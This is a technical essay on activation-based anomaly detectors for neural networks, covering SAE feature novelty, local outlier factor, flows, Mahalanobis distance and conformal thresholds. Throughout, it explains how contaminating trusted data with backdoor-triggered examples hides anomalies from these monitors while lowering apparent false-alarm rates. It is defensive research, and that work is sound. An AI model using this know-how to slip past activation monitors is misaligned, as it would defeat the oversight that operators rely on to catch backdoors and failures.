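A builder does not know the frequencies $p_j$, but the trusted set contains enough information to estimate the sum. Let $K_1$ be the number of features that fire on exactly one trusted example. The Good–Turing estimate of the number of new features on the next input is

$$\hat N = \frac{K_1}{n}$$

The estimate $K_1/n$ works because its expected value is $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$, almost the same as the sum above. In the worked example, about 90 features would fire exactly once in 1,000 trusted examples, so the estimate would be about 0.09, which is correct.

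I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 for animals that each belong to one species. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues studied the version in which each observation can have many features in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019), and proved that its error shrinks at the best possible rate as $n$ grows. From the DNA of 20 Yoruba people, they estimated that the next person would show about 88 genetic variants not yet seen in the sequenced regions. With 40 people, the estimate fell to 27. They also suggested using it to decide when further sampling is no longer worthwhile, and someone collecting trusted examples could do the same.

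The estimate requires independent examples, so a builder should count the documents in which a feature fires, not the tokens. Ayed and colleagues' confidence interval also assumes that features fire independently of one another, so it is probably too narrow for SAE features that tend to occur together.

The average number of new features per input also differs from the false-alarm rate. If new features always appear in groups of ten, an average of 0.09 per input means that only 0.9 per cent of inputs raise an alarm. A builder can estimate the alarm rate directly as the share of trusted examples that contain a feature no other trusted example has, because these are the examples that would raise an alarm if they were individually removed from the set and tested against the rest. Neither calculation can reveal a group of inputs missing from the trusted set.

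### One contaminated example is enough

A feature needs to fire only once in the trusted set to count as familiar. If one trusted example contains a backdoor trigger, every feature it activates stops contributing to the score, including any that respond to the trigger. Later inputs with the same trigger may still activate other new features, but the most informative ones no longer count.

The number of contaminated examples matters here, not their share of the set. At a contamination rate of 0.1 per cent, a set of 1,000 examples has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one contaminated example, and a set of 50,000 will contain about 50. The larger set that nearly eliminated false alarms therefore almost certainly hides the anomaly.

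Requiring several sightings before a feature counts as familiar reduces the problem, but it raises the false-positive rate. For the same 1,000 rare features, an alarm at one unfamiliar feature gives these rates:

| Trusted examples | One sighting required | Three sightings required |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 8.8% |
| 50,000 | 0.07% | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.0005% | 0.03% |

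If a feature needs three sightings to count as familiar, two contaminated examples are not enough to make it so. But the trusted set of 50,000 in the example has about 50 contaminated examples. Rare normal features each fire only about five times, so requiring more than 50 sightings would make them unfamiliar too and return the false-positive rate to 9.5 per cent. Counting sightings cannot separate a rare normal feature from an anomalous one that is equally common in the trusted set.

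### Comparing feature strengths

Two vision detectors from 2026 use SAE features without counting new ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) averages the feature strengths over all training images of each class. It scores a new image by the cosine similarity between the image's feature strengths and the average for its predicted class, then averages this score over several layers.

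Averaging makes the reference much less sensitive to single examples. If 1 per cent of a class is contaminated, the class average moves 1 per cent of the way towards the contaminated examples' average. However, a feature that has never fired before changes the similarity only slightly if the familiar features still dominate.

On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the SAE method had an average AUROC of 92.4 per cent across eight collections of unfamiliar images, compared with 89.4 for Mahalanobis distance and 87.4 for a nearest-neighbour detector. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the figures were 89.6, 74.0 and 87.2. Some of the advantage may come from using several layers, because when Karmacharya and colleagues added intermediate layers, the nearest-neighbour detector improved even more than the SAE method did.

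Shin and Kim wanted a consistent set of directions for each class, rather than features that change from image to image, so they picked the 16 features most active on average in each class and fitted a separate Gaussian in the space those features span. A 16-dimensional covariance matrix can be inverted with as few as 17 examples, so this method could suit classes with few trusted examples, although Shin and Kim used the full ImageNet training set.

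Adding the resulting distance to 18 existing detectors on seven image classifiers improved detection of anomalies similar to the normal classes in all 126 combinations. Sixteen SAE features chosen at random gave almost no improvement, so the benefit depended on choosing features typical of the class. A few contaminated examples would probably not change which features are chosen. But the distance omits everything outside the 16 directions, so detecting new features requires another score as well.

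### Distances to trusted neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector stores the trusted activations and scores a new one by its distance to the $k$-th nearest. It needs no covariance estimate, and it can handle normal examples that form two distant groups because the score does not depend on an overall mean. But it needs trusted examples near every kind of normal input. If normal activations vary freely in 10 directions, halving the typical distance to a neighbour takes about a thousand times as many examples.

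One distance threshold may not suit every group, because some groups are more spread out than others. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a sparse cluster of 400 points, a dense cluster of 100, and a single point just outside the dense one. That point is closer to its neighbours than many points in the sparse cluster are to theirs, so a threshold low enough to catch it also flags much of the sparse cluster.

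Their local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Let $N_k(a)$ be the $k$ trusted examples nearest to $a$, and let $d_k(o)$ be the distance from a trusted example $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbour. Then

$$r_k(a,o) = \max\{d_k(o),\ \lVert a-o\rVert\}, \qquad \rho_k(a) = \left[\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(a)} r_k(a,o)\right]^{-1}$$

$$\text{LOF}_k(a) = \frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(a)}\frac{\rho_k(o)}{\rho_k(a)}$$

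The local density $\rho_k$ is the inverse of the average distance to the neighbours. Taking the maximum in $r_k$ smooths out chance differences between points that are very close together. The factor is about 1 deep inside a cluster and higher where a point's surroundings are emptier than those of its neighbours.

Suppose normal examples lie about 1 unit from their neighbours and an anomaly lies 10 units from all of them. With $k = 20$, the anomaly's local outlier factor is 10. If contamination adds $c$ similar anomalies to the trusted set, each about 1 unit from it and from each other, the factor becomes $[c + 10(20-c)]/20$ for $c$ up to 20.

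| Similar anomalies in the trusted set | Distance to 20th neighbour | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.55 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 19 | 10 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |

With 20 neighbours, one contaminated example hardly matters, because the other 19 are still normal and far away. Once contaminated examples form a cluster about as large as the neighbourhood, new anomalies like them have all their neighbours inside it and look normal. A smaller neighbourhood gives less protection, and with $k = 1$ a single contaminated example is enough to hide similar anomalies. *SoftPatch+* (2024), which covers defect detection in images, describes detectors that compare each image patch with only the nearest stored patch, and warns that the search may fail if the stored patches are not all clean.

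Breunig and colleagues demonstrated the cluster effect on artificial two-dimensional data with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. The points in the group of 35 began to look like outliers only when the neighbourhood size reached 45. At smaller sizes, all their neighbours were in their own group or the group of 10. Two groups of anomalies can therefore make each other look normal until the neighbourhood is as large as both combined.

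*LOF: Identifying Density-Based Local Outliers* recommends computing the local outlier factor for a range of neighbourhood sizes and keeping the highest value. The smallest size should be at least 10, to reduce random variation, and the largest should match the biggest group of points that might all be outliers. If the contamination rate stays constant, that group grows with the trusted set. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a neighbourhood of 20 is large enough for a trusted set of 1,000 examples but too small for one of 50,000, which would contain 50 contaminated examples.

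A larger neighbourhood also makes the detector flag small normal groups. If the trusted set contains ten Portuguese examples, 10 units from everything else, a new Portuguese input gets a factor of 5.5, the same as a new anomaly gets when ten examples like it contaminate the set. The builder must collect more than $k$ examples of every group the detector should pass, and keep the number of examples of each kind of anomaly well below $k$.

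### Densities learned by a flow

A normalising flow is a neural network that computes an invertible function $f$, trained to turn a complicated distribution into a simple one. Let $z = f(a)$ be the transformed activation and $p_Z$ the simple density. The density of the original activation is

$$\log p(a) = \log p_Z(f(a)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\right|$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $a$. Where $f$ spreads nearby activations far apart, each original region receives more probability. The fitted Gaussian is a special case in which $f$ subtracts the mean and multiplies by the inverse square root of the covariance, and $p_Z$ is a standard Gaussian. A flow can also bend the space, so it can represent curved or uneven distributions.

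Training chooses $f$ to make the average log density of the fit set as high as possible, and nothing in that objective distinguishes normal examples from contaminated ones. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the fit set is a cluster of anomalies with density $p_1$, and that the normal examples have density $p_0$. A sufficiently flexible flow with plenty of data will approach

$$p(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_0(a) + \varepsilon\,p_1(a)$$

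When a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the fit set comes from an anomalous cluster, the log density inside that cluster is only $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ lower than if the whole fit set had come from there. At 1 per cent contamination, this gap is 4.6. If both groups are Gaussian in 100 dimensions, with the same spread and far apart, the log density of normal inputs has a standard deviation of about 7, which is larger than the gap. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the detector then catches about 4 per cent of new anomalies from that cluster, whereas a flow fitted to clean data would catch virtually all of them.

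Isolated contaminated examples cause a different problem if the fit set is small. A very flexible flow can increase its average log density without limit by stretching the space sharply around individual examples, giving them very high density while learning little about the region between them. Genuinely normal held-out inputs then get low density, so they are essential for deciding when to stop training.

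A few hundred trusted examples are rarely enough to train a flow or an SAE, so builders often use one trained on other data, which can have its own gaps and contamination. If a flow's training data included the anomaly, the flow can give it a high density even when the trusted set is clean. An SAE trained on the same data might learn a dedicated feature for the anomaly, which would help a novelty score as long as that feature never fires on the trusted set. If the SAE's training data lacked the anomaly, the SAE may have no suitable feature for it, and familiar features may fire instead. Using a different SAE can also change the score, since Shin and Kim cite evidence that training with different random seeds often produces substantially different features.

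### The scores compared on one model

Johnston and colleagues compared these methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same easy trusted questions and hard test questions as before. EleutherAI used flows mainly for convenience, having already trained them on the base version of Llama, which lacks the fine-tuning that created the quirky behaviour. The SAEs also came from the base model. The flows and SAEs covered only layers 23 and 29.

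| Score | What the trusted set supplies | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | Stored activations | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Mean and covariance | 0.741 |
| SAE novelty | List of features that have fired | 0.737 |
| Mahalanobis distance on flow outputs | Mean and covariance | 0.737 |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis distance on SAE features | Mean and variance of each feature | 0.729 |
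| Flow density | Nothing | 0.581 |

The top five are too close to rank, particularly since the ten task results listed for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance average 0.706, not the reported 0.741.

The flow density did much worse, and it is the only score that did not use the trusted examples. Its base was a fixed Laplace distribution, and EleutherAI concluded that either fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had shifted the transformed activations away from it. On addition, the flow density had an AUROC of 0.475, while the Mahalanobis distance on the same flow's outputs reached 0.994. The outputs therefore still contained the signal, and re-estimating the mean and covariance on trusted data recovered it. This is direct evidence that a detector can fail when a flow's training data doesn't match the data it is applied to, although it does not involve contamination.

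The AUROCs of SAE novelty and Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. Johnston and colleagues took this as a sign that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. Their results for individual tasks suggest a simpler explanation. SAE novelty averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the five arithmetic tasks and 0.48 on the other five, and the AUROCs of two detectors that both succeed on arithmetic and fail elsewhere will correlate strongly, even if the detectors flag different inputs.

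Scores based on attribution patching, which estimates how much changing parts of the network would alter its answer, correlated less strongly with Mahalanobis distance (0.60 for one such detector). They sometimes worked where activations did not, but EleutherAI reported in an earlier summary that none consistently beat activation-only detectors.

All these comparisons used a clean trusted set. The effects of contamination on SAE novelty and flows described above are derived from the methods' definitions, and the demonstration for the local outlier factor used artificial points instead of neural activations. The derivations imply that detectors with nearly equal AUROCs on clean data would perform differently if one anomaly entered a trusted set of 1,000 examples. SAE novelty would no longer treat the features that the anomaly activates as novel. In the idealised examples, a similar input's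 local outlier factor falls only from 10 to 9.55, and its squared Mahalanobis distance from 100 to about 91.

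## Setting the alarm threshold from held-out trusted examples

A squared Mahalanobis distance of 136, a local outlier factor of 5.5 and a count of two new features are on unrelated scales, and none of them shows how often normal inputs score that high. The builder can find out by scoring trusted examples that were held out of the fit and seeing where a new input's score falls among them. Examples used in the fit are unsuitable for this comparison because they score too low.

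### Ranking the new score

Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the scores of the $n$ examples in the threshold set, with higher scores meaning more anomalous. The conformal p-value of a new input with score $s$ is

$$p = \frac{1+\#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

The detector raises an alarm if $p \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate the operator will tolerate. If three of 99 held-out scores are at least as high as the new one, then $p = 4/100$, which raises an alarm at $\alpha = 0.05$ but not at $\alpha = 0.01$. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) develops much of the theory for outlier detection, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) provides software for it.

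This rule is equivalent to setting the threshold at the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of the $n$ held-out scores and raising an alarm at anything higher, as *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) does. With 1,000 examples and a 1 per cent target, the threshold is the 991st smallest score, or the tenth highest.

To see why this works, suppose the new input is normal and comes from the same distribution as the threshold set. Put its score together with the other $n$ and assume there are no ties. Nothing distinguishes the new score from the rest, so it is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks. It raises an alarm only if it is among the $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$ highest, which happens with probability

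$$\frac{\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Ties can only lower this probability. For 1,000 examples and a 1 per cent target, it is 10/1,001.

This argument makes no assumption about the density model. In the earlier example with 200 fitted examples in 100 dimensions, the textbook threshold flagged 97 per cent of normal inputs. Ranking against held-out scores lowers that rate to 1 per cent on average, without a formula for the error in the covariance, even when the activations are not Gaussian. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and the number of anomalies caught still depends on the quality of the fit. A detector that gave every input a random score would also have a false alarm rate of 1 per cent on average, but it would catch only 1 per cent of anomalies.

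The builder must fix the scoring rule before scoring the threshold set. A builder who tries several layers and keeps the one with the most convenient held-out scores has in effect used the threshold examples for fitting. All tokens from a document should go into the same part of the trusted set. Otherwise, the threshold examples will resemble the fit set more closely than new documents do.

The guarantee does not cover groups missing from the trusted set, and reweighting the scores cannot fix this. If a group is present but too rare, the builder can give its scores more weight, an extension that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe. If Portuguese makes up 2 per cent of the threshold set and 10 per cent of normal traffic, each Portuguese score gets a weight of 5 and every other score a weight of about 0.92. This correction assumes that the Portuguese examples are typical of Portuguese traffic,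 and it becomes unstable if a handful of examples carry most of the weight.

### The size of the threshold set

The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, when the new input outscores every held-out example. An alarm at $p \le \alpha$ is therefore possible only if

$$n \ge \frac1\alpha - 1$$

A target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent needs at least 99 held-out examples, and a target of 0.1 per cent needs at least 999. With 998 examples and a 0.1 per cent target, the detector never raises an alarm, however extreme the input.

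Just above the minimum number of examples, adding more can push the false-positive rate below its target. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives a lower limit on the rate of $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor/(n+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the target and $n$ is the number of held-out examples. Without ties, the rate equals this limit. For a 0.1 per cent target, the rate falls from 0.1 per cent with 999 examples to 0.05 per cent with 1,998, because the threshold remains the highest score. With one more example, the builder can use the second-highest score, and the rate returns to 0.1 per cent.

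All these rates are averages over the threshold sets a builder might have collected. A builder has only one set, and if the highest scores in it happen to be low, the detector will raise too many alarms for as long as it uses that threshold. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticises earlier detectors based on conformal p-values for guaranteeing only the average rate.

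The variation between threshold sets follows a known law. Let $\ell = \lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$, so that the threshold is the $\ell$-th highest held-out score. If scores have a continuous distribution, the share of normal inputs above this threshold, for a randomly drawn threshold set, follows

$$\text{FPR} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\ n+1-\ell)$$

The share of normal inputs that score above a random normal example is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the threshold is the $\ell$-th highest of $n$ held-out scores, the false-positive rate is the $\ell$-th smallest of $n$ such shares. It therefore has a beta distribution with mean $m = \ell/(n+1)$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(n+2)}$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and a target false-positive rate $\alpha$ of 1 per cent, the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points.

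The table gives the range that contains the actual false-positive rate for the middle 90 per cent of threshold sets.

| Held-out examples | Target 1% | Target 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% to 2.95% | No alarms possible |
| 1,000 | 0.54% to 1.57% | 0.005% to 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.84% to 1.17% | 0.054% to 0.157% |

The relative error is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so it depends on how many held-out examples lie above the threshold. Ten examples above it give a standard deviation of about a third of the target, and a hundred give a tenth. A 0.1 per cent target needs at least 999 held-out examples for alarms to be possible, but with only 999 there is a 14 per cent chance that the actual rate is more than twice the target. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) recommends using the beta law to plan how much data to collect.

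An operator who cannot risk an unlucky threshold set can also use the law to choose a higher threshold. With 1,000 examples, the sixth-highest score gives a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent for more than 90 per cent of threshold sets. This higher threshold lowers the average rate to 0.6 per cent but also makes the detector miss more anomalies. For a 0.1 per cent target with the same confidence, the operator needs about 2,300 examples, with the highest score as the threshold.

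That calculation works for one threshold chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen probability over random draws of the threshold set, they are valid for all thresholds at once. With 1,000 examples and 90 per cent confidence, one version of their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. It also raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046, so reaching a 0.1 per cent target would take about 4,600 examples.

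### Dividing a small trusted set

Every example in the threshold set is one fewer for estimating the covariance. Suppose a builder has 400 trusted examples and 100 dimensions, and wants to detect the anomalies from earlier, displaced by a squared Mahalanobis distance of 60, with a 1 per cent false-positive rate. If half the examples go into the fit set, a threshold with a false-positive rate of exactly 1 per cent would catch about 50 per cent of the anomalies. With 300 examples in the fit set, it would catch about 67 per cent. But that leaves only 100 examples for setting the threshold, so the actual false-positive rate varies more. The middle 90 per cent of rates runs from 0.05 to 2.95 per cent, compared with 0.18 to 2.35 per cent for the equal split.

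A builder can sensibly start by deciding how accurate the false-positive rate has to be, then reserve enough examples for that and use the rest to fit the detector. If too few remain to estimate the full covariance, the builder can shrink the estimate or use fewer directions, and the held-out scores will still give a valid threshold. There is no comparable fix for a threshold set that is too small for the target rate, although the operator can accept more false alarms.

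*Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) points to another cost of splitting, which is that the results depend on which examples happen to fall in each part. Reusing the data reduces all these costs. In ten-fold cross-fitting, the builder divides the trusted set into ten parts and fits ten detectors, each on nine of the parts. Every example then gets a score from the one detector that did not use it. Leave-one-out takes this further, with a separate detector for each example. If $s_{-i}$ is the score from a detector fitted without example $i$, a new input $x$ has

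$$p = \frac{1+\#\{i : s_{-i}(x_i)\ge s_{-i}(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The formula scores both $x_i$ and $x$ with the same detector. A variant that needs less computation scores the new input with one detector fitted on all the trusted examples. This works well only if removing a few examples barely changes the scores.

Leave-one-out is cheap for a single Gaussian. If example $i$ has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $D_i^2$ under the fit that includes it, its distance under the fit that excludes it is

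$$D_{-i}^2 = \frac{n^2(n-2)\,D_i^2}{(n-1)\left[(n-1)^2 - n\,D_i^2\right]}$$

With 200 examples, leaving an example out of the fit raises its score from 99.5 to 201, or from 150 to about 622. In the case with 400 trusted examples, leave-one-out would let the builder fit on nearly all of them, raising detection to about 74 per cent.

However, the exact guarantee no longer holds, because the detectors share most of their fit data. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, therefore tested such methods on eight standard data sets. They set the threshold with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which processes a batch of $m$ inputs together and limits the expected share of alarms that are false. To keep that share below $q$, the procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $kq/m$, and flags the inputs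 with the $k$ smallest p-values.

This makes small p-values especially valuable. If the batch has 1,000 inputs and $q$ is 10 per cent, flagging just one input requires a p-value of 0.0001 or less, which is only possible with at least 9,999 held-out examples. Flagging ten together requires ten p-values of 0.001 or less, which are possible with 999 examples.

The table gives detection rates for one of the three detectors tested, an isolation forest, which scores a record by how few random cuts it takes to separate it from the others. The target share of false alarms was 10 per cent.

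| Data set | Records | Single split | Ten folds | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 223 | 2.7% | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| WDBC | 367 | 23.2% | 22.0% | 32.5% |
| Breast | 683 | 22.0% | 56.1% | 57.4% |
| Musk | 3,062 | 8.1% | 0.3% | Not tested |
| Satellite | 6,435 | 39.4% | 38.9% | Not tested |

Reusing the data made a large difference on two of the three small sets and little or none on Satellite. On Musk, cross-fitting did worse. Across all the tests, Hennhöfer and Preisach found one clear failure to control false alarms, in a bootstrap method that scored new inputs with a single detector fitted on all the data. Of that method's alarms, 18.9 per cent were false. For a builder with a few hundred trusted examples, cross-fitting is probably worth the loss of an exact guarantee. A single split is simpler and gives up little when there are tens of thousands.

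### Anomalies in the threshold set

Now suppose the fit set is clean but a threshold set of 1,000 examples contains ten anomalies, all of which score higher than any normal input. At a 1 per cent target, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, which belongs to the lowest-scoring of these anomalies. A normal input has at least ten scores above it, so its p-value is at least 11/1,001, which is above 1 per cent, and the detector never flags it. The detector flags a new anomaly only if it scores above that threshold.

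If new anomalies come from the same distribution as the ten, this happens ten times out of eleven, since the new anomaly is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven. Detection gets much worse as the threshold set includes more anomalies.

| Anomalies among 1,000 held-out examples | False-positive rate | Detection rate for similar anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 100% |
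| 10 | 0% | 91% |
| 20 | 0% | 48% |
| 50 | 0% | 20% |

When anomalies fill all the places above the threshold, the detection rate is $\ell/(n_1+1)$, where $n_1$ is the number of anomalies in the threshold set. This is roughly the target false-positive rate divided by the contamination rate, so a larger threshold set with the same contamination rate does not help. A lower target false-positive rate reduces detection further because it leaves fewer places above the threshold.

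The detector can miss anomalies of a different kind from the contaminants more often. If normal inputs score around 100 and the ten contaminants score around 400, the detector will always miss a new anomaly that scores 250, even though that is far above the score of every normal input.

### The bound for a contaminated threshold set

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general version of this result. Let the threshold set contain $n_0$ normal examples and $n_1$ anomalies, with $n = n_0 + n_1$. Let $\hat Q$ be the threshold and $\hat F_1(\hat Q)$ the share of the contaminating anomalies that score at or below it. For a new normal input,

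$$P(p\le\alpha) \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\left(1-\alpha-\mathbb E\big[\hat F_1(\hat Q)\big]\right)$$

The proof extends the ranking argument. Including the new input's score, there are $n+1$ scores, and at most $\alpha(n+1)$ of them can rank high enough to raise an alarm. High-scoring contaminants take some of these ranks, and normal scores take the rest. Each of the $n_0+1$ normal scores is equally likely to be the new input's, so the false-positive rate is at most the number of remaining ranks divided by $n_0+1$, which rearranges to the bound above.

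The threshold set produces too few false alarms if $\mathbb E[\hat F_1(\hat Q)] < 1-\alpha$. At a 1 per cent target, this means more than 1 per cent of the contaminants must score above the threshold on average. A detector that flags these anomalies more often than normal inputs will usually meet this condition. If the contaminants have the same score distribution as normal examples, they don't affect the false-positive rate.

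### Measurements on nine data sets

Bashari and colleagues tested this on six image tasks and three tables of records: Shuttle (a standard outlier-detection benchmark), credit-card transactions with some frauds, and network connections from the KDD Cup 1999 data. For the tables, they used an isolation forest, with 5,000 examples in the fit set (2,000 for the credit-card data) and 2,500 in the threshold set. In each image task, CIFAR-10 pictures were normal and the anomalies came from one other collection, which was handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet.

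The image detector capped unusually large activations in a trained classifier, passed the result through the classifier's last layer, and calculated a score from the outputs. It did not fit a density to the activations. The fit set had 2,000 images and the threshold set 3,000, both with the same contamination rate. The fit set determined only the level of the cap, so these results mainly show the effect of contaminating the threshold set.

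Each cell in the next table gives the false-positive rate followed by the detection rate at a 1 per cent target, averaged over the six image tasks. The detection rate is calculated from the individual task results.

| Threshold set | 1% contaminated | 3% contaminated | 5% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 0.8%, 21% | 0.5%, 16% | 0.4%, 12% |
| All anomalies removed | 1.0%, 25% | 1.0%, 25% | 0.9%, 24% |
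| Highest scores deleted | 1.7%, 34% | 2.7%, 44% | 3.6%, 50% |
| Fifty highest scores checked | 1.0%, 25% | 1.0%, 24% | 0.8%, 22% |

At 5 per cent contamination, the detector caught half as many anomalies as it would have with a clean threshold set. The measured false-positive rates agree closely with the bound. With 150 anomalies among 3,000 examples and a detection rate of 12 per cent, the bound is 1 per cent minus 150/2,851 times 11 percentage points, which is about 0.4 per cent. The same calculation gives 0.5 per cent at 3 per cent contamination and 0.8 per cent at 1 per cent contamination, both of which match the measurements.

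The rates didn't fall to zero here, unlike in the invented example, because this detector separated the two groups poorly and most contaminants scored below the threshold. A better detector would score contaminants higher, so contamination would reduce its false-positive rate even further. Its detection rate could also fall further. In the invented example, the detector separated the groups perfectly but detected only 20 per cent at 5 per cent contamination.

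The results on the tabular data followed the same pattern. Higher contamination rates in those experiments also made the isolation forest itself worse at distinguishing anomalies.

### Deleting high scores and checking them by hand

Bashari and colleagues tested a remedy they call Naive-Trim, which deletes the highest scores on the assumption that contaminants usually score high. They made the test favourable by deleting exactly as many examples as there were anomalies, but the false-positive rate still rose to 1.7, 2.7 and 3.6 per cent at the three contamination rates.

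Some normal examples also have high scores. At 5 per cent contamination, the method deleted the 150 highest of 3,000 scores and set the threshold at the 28th highest of the remaining 2,850, which was originally the 178th highest. Since 3.6 per cent of normal images scored above this threshold, roughly 100 of those 178 scores belonged to normal images. Deleting most of these made the threshold too low.

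Naive-Trim caught 50 per cent of the anomalies, about twice as many as with a clean threshold set, but only because it accepted nearly four times as many false alarms. It would do even more harm if the set were not contaminated, because deleting the top 5 per cent of a clean set and then aiming for a 1 per cent false-positive rate gives a rate of about 6 per cent.

The Label-Trim method has a person check the highest-scoring examples and delete only those that turn out to be anomalies. With 50 checks, it recovered all the detection lost at 1 per cent contamination and nearly all of that lost at 3 per cent. At 5 per cent, it raised the detection rate from 12 to 22 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for a clean set.

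So few checks are enough because only the highest scores affect the threshold. At a 1 per cent target, the threshold in the image experiments was the 30th-highest score out of 3,000. Removing an anomaly above the threshold lowers it to the next score down, while removing one far below hardly changes it. Checking the top 50 therefore finds most of the anomalies that affect the threshold, even when the set contains 150 in total.

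Bashari and colleagues also used the 50 checks to build a small clean threshold set from randomly chosen examples. At a 1 per cent target it raised no alarms, because that target needs at least 99 examples. On the network data, some larger sets of this kind detected more anomalies on average than the full clean set, but only because their false-positive rates varied widely.

Label-Trim has an approximate guarantee if the number of checks is at most $\alpha(n+1)$. That limit would be 30 in the image experiments at a 1 per cent target, so the guarantee does not cover the good results with 50 checks. The method also depends on the person checking to recognise an anomaly, which is difficult if a backdoored model gave the correct answer. If they miss it, the example stays in the threshold set as normal and the detector remains as insensitive as before.

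### When contaminants do not score high

The reassurance about false positives fails if the contaminants score low. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for particle physics, where the contaminants are real signals in the reference data. According to the paper, the false-positive rate can exceed the target if the contamination is adversarial, if the leaked signals score low, or if they enter the data used to train the score. Anomalies in the fit set matter because they can lower the scores of similar anomalies in the threshold set. If the threshold set is clean, the ranking argument still limits false positives, even if contamination has badly damaged the fit.

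The bound of Bashari and colleagues also limits how far the false-positive rate can rise. In the worst case, every contaminant scores at or below the threshold, so $\hat F_1(\hat Q) = 1$ and the limit becomes $\alpha(n+1)/(n_0+1)$. With 50 low-scoring anomalies among 1,000 examples and a 1 per cent target, the false-positive rate could rise to at most 1.05 per cent. The more serious problem is that the detector will miss anomalies with such low scores whether or not the threshold set contains any.

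With conformal calibration, contamination that scores high causes some missed detections but doesn't create false discoveries. The physics paper describes this as failing safe, which suits a physicist who wants to avoid announcing a particle that doesn't exist. For an operator watching for a rare and damaging failure in a neural network, a missed anomaly is the more dangerous error, and contamination makes it more likely while the false-alarm figures appear to improve.

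An unexpectedly low alarm rate can therefore be a sign of contamination. With 3,000 clean threshold examples and a 1 per cent target, the actual false-positive rate has a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. A rate of 0.4 per cent on ordinary traffic, as at 5 per cent contamination in the image experiments, would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But the threshold set might instead contain more unusual normal inputs than real traffic does. The builder would have to inspect the highest-scoring trusted examples to tell which explanation is right.

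## How contaminated examples hide anomalies from a Gaussian fit

A clean threshold set limits false positives, but it can't restore the detections lost to anomalies in the fit set. A Gaussian fit loses these detections through masking, in which the anomalies increase the estimated variance along the directions that separate them from normal examples.

### A group displaced in one direction

Suppose normal activations have mean 0 and variance $\lambda$ along some direction, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the fit set consists of anomalies that differ from normal examples only in having mean $\delta$ along that direction. If the fit set is large, the effect on the score follows in three steps.

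1. The estimated mean moves from 0 to $\varepsilon\delta$.
2. The estimated variance rises from $\lambda$ to $\lambda+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$. The extra term comes from the gap between the two groups, since the normal examples now lie $\varepsilon\delta$ from the overall mean on average and the anomalies lie $(1-\varepsilon)\delta$ from it.
3. A later anomaly at $\delta$ has a squared distance along this direction of

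$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2\,\delta^2}{\lambda+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2} \;<\; \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With a clean fit set, the squared distance would be $\delta^2/\lambda$, which has no upper limit. With contamination, the numerator and denominator both grow with $\delta^2$, so the ratio levels off. At a contamination rate of 1 per cent, true squared distances of 100, 400 and 10,000 become 49, 79 and 98, and the squared distance stays below 99 however large $\delta$ is.

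The same formula applied earlier to adding a missing group of normal inputs, because it doesn't depend on whether the group is harmless.

The limit also holds for small samples and non-Gaussian data, because it follows from algebra alone. If $m$ of the $n$ fitted examples have exactly the same activation, its squared distance is at most $(n-1)(n-m)/(nm)$. When $m = 1$, this equals the maximum given earlier, $(n-1)^2/n$.

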